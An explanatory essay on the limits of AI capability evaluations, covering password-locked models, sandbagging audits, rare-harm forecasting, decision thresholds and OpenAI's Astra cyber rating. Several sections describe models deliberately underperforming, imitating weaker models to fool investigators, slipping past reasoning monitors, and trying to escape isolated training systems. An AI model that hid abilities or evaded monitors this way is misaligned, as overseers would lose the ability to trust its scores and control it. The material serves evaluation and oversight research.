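Fine-tuning on human examples can also teach a model to work in a way that doesn't suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts might lose an approach that works well for it.

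### Abilities hidden on purpose

Evaluators usually can't check whether fine-tuning has brought out a model's full capability, because they don't know what its full capability is. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the resulting scores with the models' scores when given the password.

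The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters. The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

| Training without the password | Result |
|---|---|
| One good example, for tasks with long answers | Often recovered most of the hidden ability |
| A few hundred good examples, for multiple-choice questions | Recovered most of it |
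| Examples from a mediocre model | Often fell far short of the score with the password |
| Good examples from one of several locked subjects | Usually unlocked the others too |
| Good examples from a subject that was never locked | Had little effect |
| Rewards for correct answers, with no examples | Worked only if the visible answers were good enough to build on |

In one version of the reward method, the model made 640 attempts per round for 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This version failed when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reinforce, as happened in maths when it imitated a very weak model.

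*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) also tested a stronger lock called circuit breaking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses the same kind of lock and describes it as further training that changes both the model's answers and its internal representations when the password is absent. Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reports that prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions from both kinds of locked model. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model, so an evaluator who had tried only prompts would have missed it.

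These experiments can turn a score into an upper limit if natural abilities are as easy to recover as locked ones. Suppose fine-tuning recovered at least 90% of the locked performance in every experiment. An evaluator might assume that fine-tuning also recovers at least 90% of a new model's performance. If the new model then scored 6 hours after fine-tuning, its true limit would be at most about 6.7 hours.

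Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why natural abilities could be harder to recover than password-locked ones. A password lock can be a simple rule, whereas a natural ability may stay hidden for more complicated reasons. With the password, a locked model usually imitated a strong model that the researchers had trained specifically for the task, which may have made the hidden skill easier to recover than a natural one. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still a small number.

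The password also reveals only what a prompt can bring out, so these experiments don't show how much a model would gain from better tools or extensive further training. Researchers can lock an ability only if they already know how to elicit it, so they can't test whether fine-tuning would recover an ability that nobody has learned to elicit.

### Detecting a model that holds back

A developer could also try to show that a model isn't sandbagging. Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence:

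- The model isn't able to think of sandbagging as a strategy.
- Its scores follow the trend from earlier models.
- It doesn't fail easy tasks while passing hard ones.

It is harder to argue that a model did its best on a test now that some models can tell a test from real use. An unusual pattern of scores might reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming, if it does so clumsily, but only for abilities where people have a good idea of what scores to expect.

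*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well investigators could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless a password was present. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

The investigators first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity for signs of deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

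Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on one correct example of the test task restored full performance in the sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so the investigators couldn't treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. An evaluator looking for a model's ceiling doesn't need to know why a score rose, because any higher score shows that the earlier one was below the ceiling.

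The example had to come from the task the model was sandbagging on. Training on other tasks didn't work, which fits the 2024 finding that examples from an unlocked subject had little effect. Evaluators can provide such an example for a quiz, but they may not be able to for an ability that no human expert or trusted model can demonstrate.

Taylor and colleagues built all the sandbagging models from one base model, and they caution that it may be harder to elicit the full capabilities of models that have their own reasons to sandbag. They also tested too few models to estimate a detection rate. So if a model passes the same checks, nobody can say how much less likely it is to be sandbagging.

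Mahran describes two other recent lines of work. Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights, which normally makes a model perform worse. Some sandbagging models performed better, probably because the noise disrupted the sandbagging before it damaged the skill. Li and colleagues (2025) used an AI monitor to read models' reasoning. Of the sandbagging attempts that lowered a model's score, the monitor missed 2–6% when the models weren't told about it and 16–36% when they were.

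### Extrapolating beyond the test

An evaluator can estimate how far scores would rise with more effort, most simply by fitting a curve to scores at several budgets and extending it. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points, so an evaluator could estimate the success rate at ten times the largest tested budget. That estimate assumes that the pattern continues and that nobody finds a more efficient way to use the tokens.

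Other methods estimate how often a model will do something too rare to appear in testing. A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe that a test is informative even when every response is harmless, because some prompts are more likely than others to produce a harmful response. One prompt might do so once in 10,000 tries and another once in a billion.

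Their method has three steps:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p of a harmful response and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.
3. Extend the line to prompts as rare as one in the number that users will send.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful response, and the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The line then gives the following forecast.

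| Number of prompts | Chance of harm from the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts cuts the number of zeros in the odds by a third, so odds of one in a million become one in 10,000, then about one in 500, then about one in 60.

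Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest prompt among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

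The method assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the same assumption when it calculates the chance that at least one of n new prompts is riskier than some level τ:

P(at least one above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

where F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ. If 99.999% of prompts are below that level, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100,000 is above it. This works for ordinary users who happen to send a bad prompt. An attacker who reads about new methods and adapts after each failure isn't drawing prompts at random, and Jones and colleagues limited their misuse tests to attackers who don't adapt.

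Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can fail badly on real prompts. They used real users' messages labelled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used a sample of 250 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest prompts among 2,050. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the larger set was only about eight times the size of the sample.

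Extrapolating from the highest test scores can fail if the scores don't continue along a straight line. It can also fail if the test contains no examples of a rare and especially risky kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is of that kind, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none, but a million user prompts would include about 100. The test scores can fit the line perfectly and still give no warning, because they contain no information about the missing kind.

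Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tuned models so that their riskiest responses followed the line more closely. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 and about 60.

Both forecasts rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In principle, the theory can also estimate a finite ceiling. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) gives the standard approximation for values above a high level u, which we can write as

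P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

where σ sets the scale and γ the shape of the tail. If γ is negative, no value can exceed u − σ/γ. If it is zero or positive, there is no upper limit.

Suppose many teams test the same model independently, and an analyst fits this formula to scores above 6 hours, with σ equal to 1 hour. If γ is −0.5, the ceiling is 8 hours. If γ is −0.1, the ceiling is 16 hours, and if γ is zero, there is no ceiling. The analyst would need a precise estimate of γ from only the few highest scores. The estimate also couldn't allow for a better method that none of the teams had thought of.

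### Whether a test needs the model's cooperation

Mahran argues that no test of a model's behaviour can establish an upper limit on its capability unless the model cooperates. His theory describes both models and evaluators in terms of which inputs they can tell apart.

In one example, an evaluator grades worked solutions to maths problems but looks only at the final answer, a single digit. One model reads both the reasoning and the answer, and another reads only the answer. The first model can ignore the reasoning and give exactly the same replies as the second, so the evaluator can't tell which one it is testing.

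A model can't hide a weakness the way it can hide an ability. If it can't tell an 8 from a 3, it must give the same reply to both, so it will get at least one wrong when they need different replies. But a model that can tell them apart could give a wrong reply on purpose, so a failure shows that a model lacks an ability only if it was trying to pass.

Replacing the evaluator with a more perceptive one would help against imperfect imitation, but not against a model that exactly reproduces the replies of a weaker one. This is almost true by definition, since identical replies get identical test results. The theory adds an account of when such imitation is possible, which depends on several assumptions:

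- The model's reply depends only on what it perceives in the current input, with no memory of earlier questions. Any randomness counts as part of the input.
- The evaluator sees only the model's replies. Fine-tuning and noise change the model, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.
- The model knows how the weaker one would behave and can work out the replies.

Mahran proves that suitable replies exist, but not that a real model could find them. A model that imitates imperfectly might give itself away, but to notice, an evaluator would still need to know how an honest weak model behaves. In the audit by Taylor and colleagues, the sandbagging models that had learned to copy a weaker model's answers got past investigators who relied on transcripts and prompts, which suggests that imitation doesn't have to be perfect to work.

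The theory also covers only part of what evaluators mean by capability. Many tasks require telling inputs apart, but that ability isn't enough to do them. For example, a program that copies its input can respond differently to any two inputs without being able to do anything useful with them.

Mahran defines a cooperative model as one that passes whenever its perception allows. Honesty alone doesn't meet this definition, because an honest model may fail if it misunderstands what the evaluator wants. An official who wants an upper limit on capability from behaviour alone therefore has to assume both that the model was honest and that the evaluator got its best performance. Mahran suggests adding evidence that the model can't influence, such as a system log it can't write to. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help, because it controls the explanation too.

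### Strict and probabilistic limits

Some evaluators accept that strict guarantees are out of reach but think useful probabilistic limits are possible. A strict guarantee would show that a model can't do something no matter what methods anyone later invents. A probabilistic limit might be a 95% chance that a team with $1 million won't get the model past 8 hours within the next year.

To set an upper limit on a model's capability, evaluators would measure how scores rise with money, staff time and computing power, then estimate the scores that 10 or 100 times as much would produce. They would allow for better elicitation methods based on how quickly past methods improved, and widen the range if earlier forecasts had often been wrong. If scores were too irregular to forecast, that would be a reason for more caution. Sceptics reply that the result would still depend heavily on expert judgement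 about which risks are acceptable and which possibilities the tests had covered.

This position is compatible with Mahran's argument. He shows that behaviour alone can't prove that a model is cooperating, but an official can still use other evidence to judge that cooperation is 99% likely. It is harder to find out whether the stated probabilities are right.

If evaluators set many 95% limits, later results should exceed about one in 20 of them. A short record can't confirm this. If the true rate were 15%, three times the claimed rate, there would still be an 18% chance that later results would exceed at most one of 20 limits. A limit may also hold only because nobody has seriously tried to exceed it, so evaluators would have to keep testing old models with new methods to learn how good their forecasts were. Even a long and accurate record would be weak evidence about the first model to sandbag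 successfully, because the earlier forecasts would all have been about models that didn't.

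## How decisions can be made with lower bounds

Suppose the danger threshold is 10 hours. A valid score of 12 hours would show that a model has crossed it, even if the model's upper limit is unknown. A lower bound of 6.1 hours, the highest of the three evaluators' scores, doesn't show whether the model has crossed the threshold, but the official still has to decide what to do with it.

Leaving aside luck in the score, the model is over the threshold if the elicitation gap is more than 3.9 hours. The official therefore needs to know how likely a gap that large is and how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

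### The break-even probability

One mistake is to restrict a model that is really below the threshold. Call its cost D, for delay, though it also includes the useful work that people can't do with the model. The other is to release a model that is really above the threshold without extra safeguards. Call its cost H, for harm. If p is the probability that the gap exceeds 3.9 hours, restricting the model has an expected loss of (1 − p)D and releasing it has an expected loss of pH. The two are equal when p is

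p* = D / (D + H)

Suppose a needless restriction costs $50 million and a mistaken release costs $950 million. Restricting the model then has the lower expected cost if the probability that it is above the threshold is more than 50/1,000, or 5%. An official who is 90% sure that the model is below the threshold should still restrict it, because there is a 10% chance that it is above.

To find p, the official needs a probability distribution for the gap. A simple choice is an exponential distribution, in which larger gaps are less likely. If the average gap is m hours, the chance of a gap above 3.9 hours is e^(−3.9/m).

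| Average gap | Chance that the gap exceeds 3.9 hours | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% | Release |
| 1.3 hours | 5% | Either |
| 2 hours | 14% | Restrict |
| 4 hours | 38% | Restrict |

With these costs, the decision depends on whether the average gap is more or less than 1.3 hours. The three scores can't show which it is, however closely they agree.

The official can also restrict the model for now and pay for a better test. With an average gap of 2 hours, the expected loss is about $43 million from restricting the model and $135 million from releasing it. A test that settled the question would be worth up to $43 million. Epoch's whole effort on the Erdős problems cost about $220,000, so even a much more thorough test could cost far less than that.

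### Safety margins and early warnings

A developer can avoid repeating this calculation for every model by setting a safety margin, which means acting when a score comes within a certain distance of the threshold. Under the exponential distribution, the margin that minimises expected losses is

margin = m × ln((D + H)/D)

With an average gap of 2 hours and the same costs, this comes to 6 hours, so the developer would restrict any model that scores above 4 hours. A margin is reliable only if the gap rarely exceeds it.

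OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each dangerous ability it tracks. A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI designs its evaluations to indicate when a model "may have" reached a threshold, which is a lower standard of proof than showing that it has.

Under the framework, OpenAI would also respond to sandbagging, either by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored if it had tried. This bound works like a safety margin, and it assumes that someone can estimate the most the model could have held back. In the audit by Taylor and colleagues, investigators often couldn't tell whether a model was holding back at all.

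*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes early-warning thresholds as the usual approach in developers' safety plans at the time. A developer picks a precursor, an easier ability that it expects to appear before the dangerous one, and tests for it. If a model shows the precursor, the developer stops until it has suitable precautions in place.

This leaves less room for error than it may seem to. Suppose the danger threshold is 10 hours, the early warning is at 5 hours, and the developer tests its latest model every three months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 1.68 between tests. The latest model could score just under 5 hours at one test and its successor 8.4 hours at the next, even with no improvement in elicitation. If the successor's ceiling is more than about 19% above its score, it could reach the danger threshold before the developer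 gets the warning.

The warning also fails if the precursor and the dangerous ability appear together, or if a model can acquire the dangerous ability without the precursor. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a method for predicting how large the gap between the two will be, or whether there will be one.

### When OpenAI couldn't rule out an ability

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can meet this threshold in either of two ways:

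- It finds previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develops working attacks on them without human help.
- It devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI had expert assessments and results from only a few days of internal tests. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new controls. These steps were narrower than the framework's response to a model that has definitely reached Critical, which is to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

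A lower bound never rules out a higher ability, so "cannot rule out" is literally true of every model. Yet OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High rather than Critical. In effect, it judged that Sol's elicitation gap was too small to matter and that Astra's might be large enough to matter. The August announcement gives no figure for either gap, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

OpenAI then ran more tests, and its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concludes that the model does meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into training data, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. In separate tests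 led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

The newly discovered flaws are better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra couldn't have memorised them from published reports. The finding still took some judgement, because OpenAI's examples come from browsers and one operating system, whereas the threshold refers to "many" systems. The published benchmark results reflect the access available through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work, so they are lower bounds for approved users, not for members of the public using the default version.

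The question of resource class also arises with GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI rated Critical in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. If people guided that work, the result is a lower bound on what experts can do with the model. The first route to Critical requires the model to work without human help, so the count alone wouldn't show that the model meets it.

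The early restrictions on Astra were not a false alarm, though one case can't show how often such restrictions will be false alarms. The restrictions also had drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

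Constantin also reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company had introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. Strong safeguards make the elicitation gap less important, because if they would contain even a model at the Critical threshold, the developer doesn't have to prove that the model is below it.

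Tests of safeguards have the same limitation as tests of ability. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the isolated systems where it trains models, but a failure to escape doesn't prove that those systems have no weakness.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which is for developers of the most capable models, commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. At a minimum, their evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might realistically misuse the model, and must test it with tools and a harness like those it is likely to have in use.

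This approach assumes that the gap for a group of attackers is close to zero once evaluators are as good at elicitation as they are. If the assumption holds, a score of 6.1 hours is roughly the ceiling for those attackers, and the model is below a 10-hour threshold for them. The assumption can fail if the attackers greatly outnumber the testers or if someone publishes a better method after the test.

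The Code partly allows for such failures. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for uncertainties such as under-elicitation and improvements after the assessment. They choose the size of the margin themselves, so two developers could follow the same procedure, get the same score and reach opposite decisions.

### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind any claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Developers would have to justify each one, and independent experts would review the justifications. For a model that already exists, the paper identifies three main assumptions:

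1. The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the test task would also fail the real dangerous task.
3. The evaluators have adequately drawn out the model's abilities.

Another seven apply to forecasts about future models, including the assumption that the precursor will appear early enough to give a warning.

They think developers may be able to justify the three assumptions for misuse by people, partly because evaluators can have deeper access to the model than the public has. For a model acting on its own, there is no human group to match, and they see no clear way to justify the third assumption.

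Under this proposal, the developer of the 6.1-hour model would have to explain why it believes the gap is below 3.9 hours. Reviewers could then challenge that specific claim, for example by asking for a run with 20 times the tokens.

If a developer can't justify its assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart would limit conclusions about the model to its performance on the specific tests. For high-risk systems, they want development to stop unless the assumptions hold with "very high probability".

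A low score can give a regulator grounds to approve a model, even though nobody can prove that an elicitation gap is small. If low scores were not evidence, a regulator would have no grounds to approve any model, including GPT-4, whose time horizon was about 4 minutes. To cross a 10-hour threshold, GPT-4's ceiling would have to be 150 times its score.

A low score is informative once there is a defensible distribution for the gap between the score and the model's actual capability. If that gap averages 2 hours and the break-even probability is 5%, the scores lead to different decisions.

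| Score | Gap needed to cross 10 hours | Chance of a gap that large | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 9.5 hours | 0.9% | Release |
| 4 hours | 6 hours | 5% | Either |
| 6.1 hours | 3.9 hours | 14% | Restrict |
| 9 hours | 1 hour | 61% | Restrict |

The objection is stronger when the possible harm is very large. If a mistaken release would cost $50 billion instead of $950 million, the break-even probability drops to 0.1%, and even the model that scored half an hour would fail. A model that weak would probably have a smaller average gap, which the simple distribution ignores. Better elicitation could solve this problem. If evaluators had good evidence that their average gap was only half an hour, the required margin would be about 3.5 hours, and the 6.1-hour model could pass even at the higher cost.

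Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can justify a distribution of gaps. The distribution would have to come from retests under similar conditions, because gaps vary so much between tests. AISI's larger token budget for hacking tasks added about 12 hours to the strongest models' time horizon. In an exponential distribution with an average of 2 hours, a gap at least that large would occur about once in 400 cases. An official who used that distribution for tests with small token budgets would badly underestimate the risk.

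### Reporting a score as a lower bound

Readers can choose a suitable distribution only if they know how the evaluator got the score. To let them treat it as a censored measurement, a report needs to include:

- the budget for each run in tokens, time and money
- the harness and tools
- the kind of access, including whether the tested version refuses dangerous requests
- how many runs hit a limit, counted separately from those that ended in a wrong answer
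- whether scores were still rising at the largest budget
- a "greater than or equal to" sign (≥) on any value that a limit determined

An invented example is: "50% time horizon ≥ 6.1 hours, with our own harness, ordinary paid access and 5 million tokens per run. Of 1,000 runs, 180 hit the token limit. The estimate rose by 0.9 hours when we last doubled the budget." This takes little more space than the score alone, and an official can see from it that a larger budget would probably give a higher score.

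The number of failed runs that hit the token limit shows how much a larger token budget could help. If 55 of 100 runs succeed and another 30 fail after hitting the limit, a larger budget alone could raise the success rate to at most 85%. If only two had failed that way, it could reach at most 57%, and an evaluator would do better to spend money improving the harness or prompts.

AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of score against budget, especially if performance may still be rising. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computing power no longer helps a model solve harder tasks. At that budget, the evaluator could drop the ≥ sign with respect to tokens, but a better harness or better prompts might still raise the score. Because large budgets are expensive, AISI is developing ways to forecast their results from cheaper runs.

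*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) shows how to report such values for many models at once. Dai and Fan tested how far language models can count, as a simple case of work in which every step changes a running total. A model sees a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and has to give the exact number. The test starts with one item and adds one at a time. A model's counting capacity is the longest row for which it still gives the exact number most of the time.

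The catalogue has 296 measurements of 205 models, because some models took the test both with and without reasoning. It lists what set the limit in each measurement. In 256 cases it was wrong answers. In 38 others the model ran out of output tokens before it could answer, so the catalogue marks the capacity with a ≥ sign. The other two ended in technical errors.

The ≥ sign prevents some easy mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a capacity of 320 items without reasoning and ≥264 with it. Without the sign, readers could conclude that reasoning made the model worse at counting, but the model may have needed more tokens. Dai and Fan gave four times as many tokens to 16 reasoning configurations that had run out. The median increase in capacity was about a dozen items, and ten of the 16 still had no definite limit.

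Dai and Fan leave the capped measurements out of their overall figures, such as the median capacity of 50 items. This could bias the median, since nearly all the capped cases come from models that use many tokens to reason. But the catalogue lists those cases, so readers can count them and redo the calculation with a method for censored data.

Even the values without a ≥ sign are exact only for this test. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). The models also had no tools. With code, they could count far longer rows correctly, so every capacity in the catalogue is a lower bound for a programmer who lets them run it.
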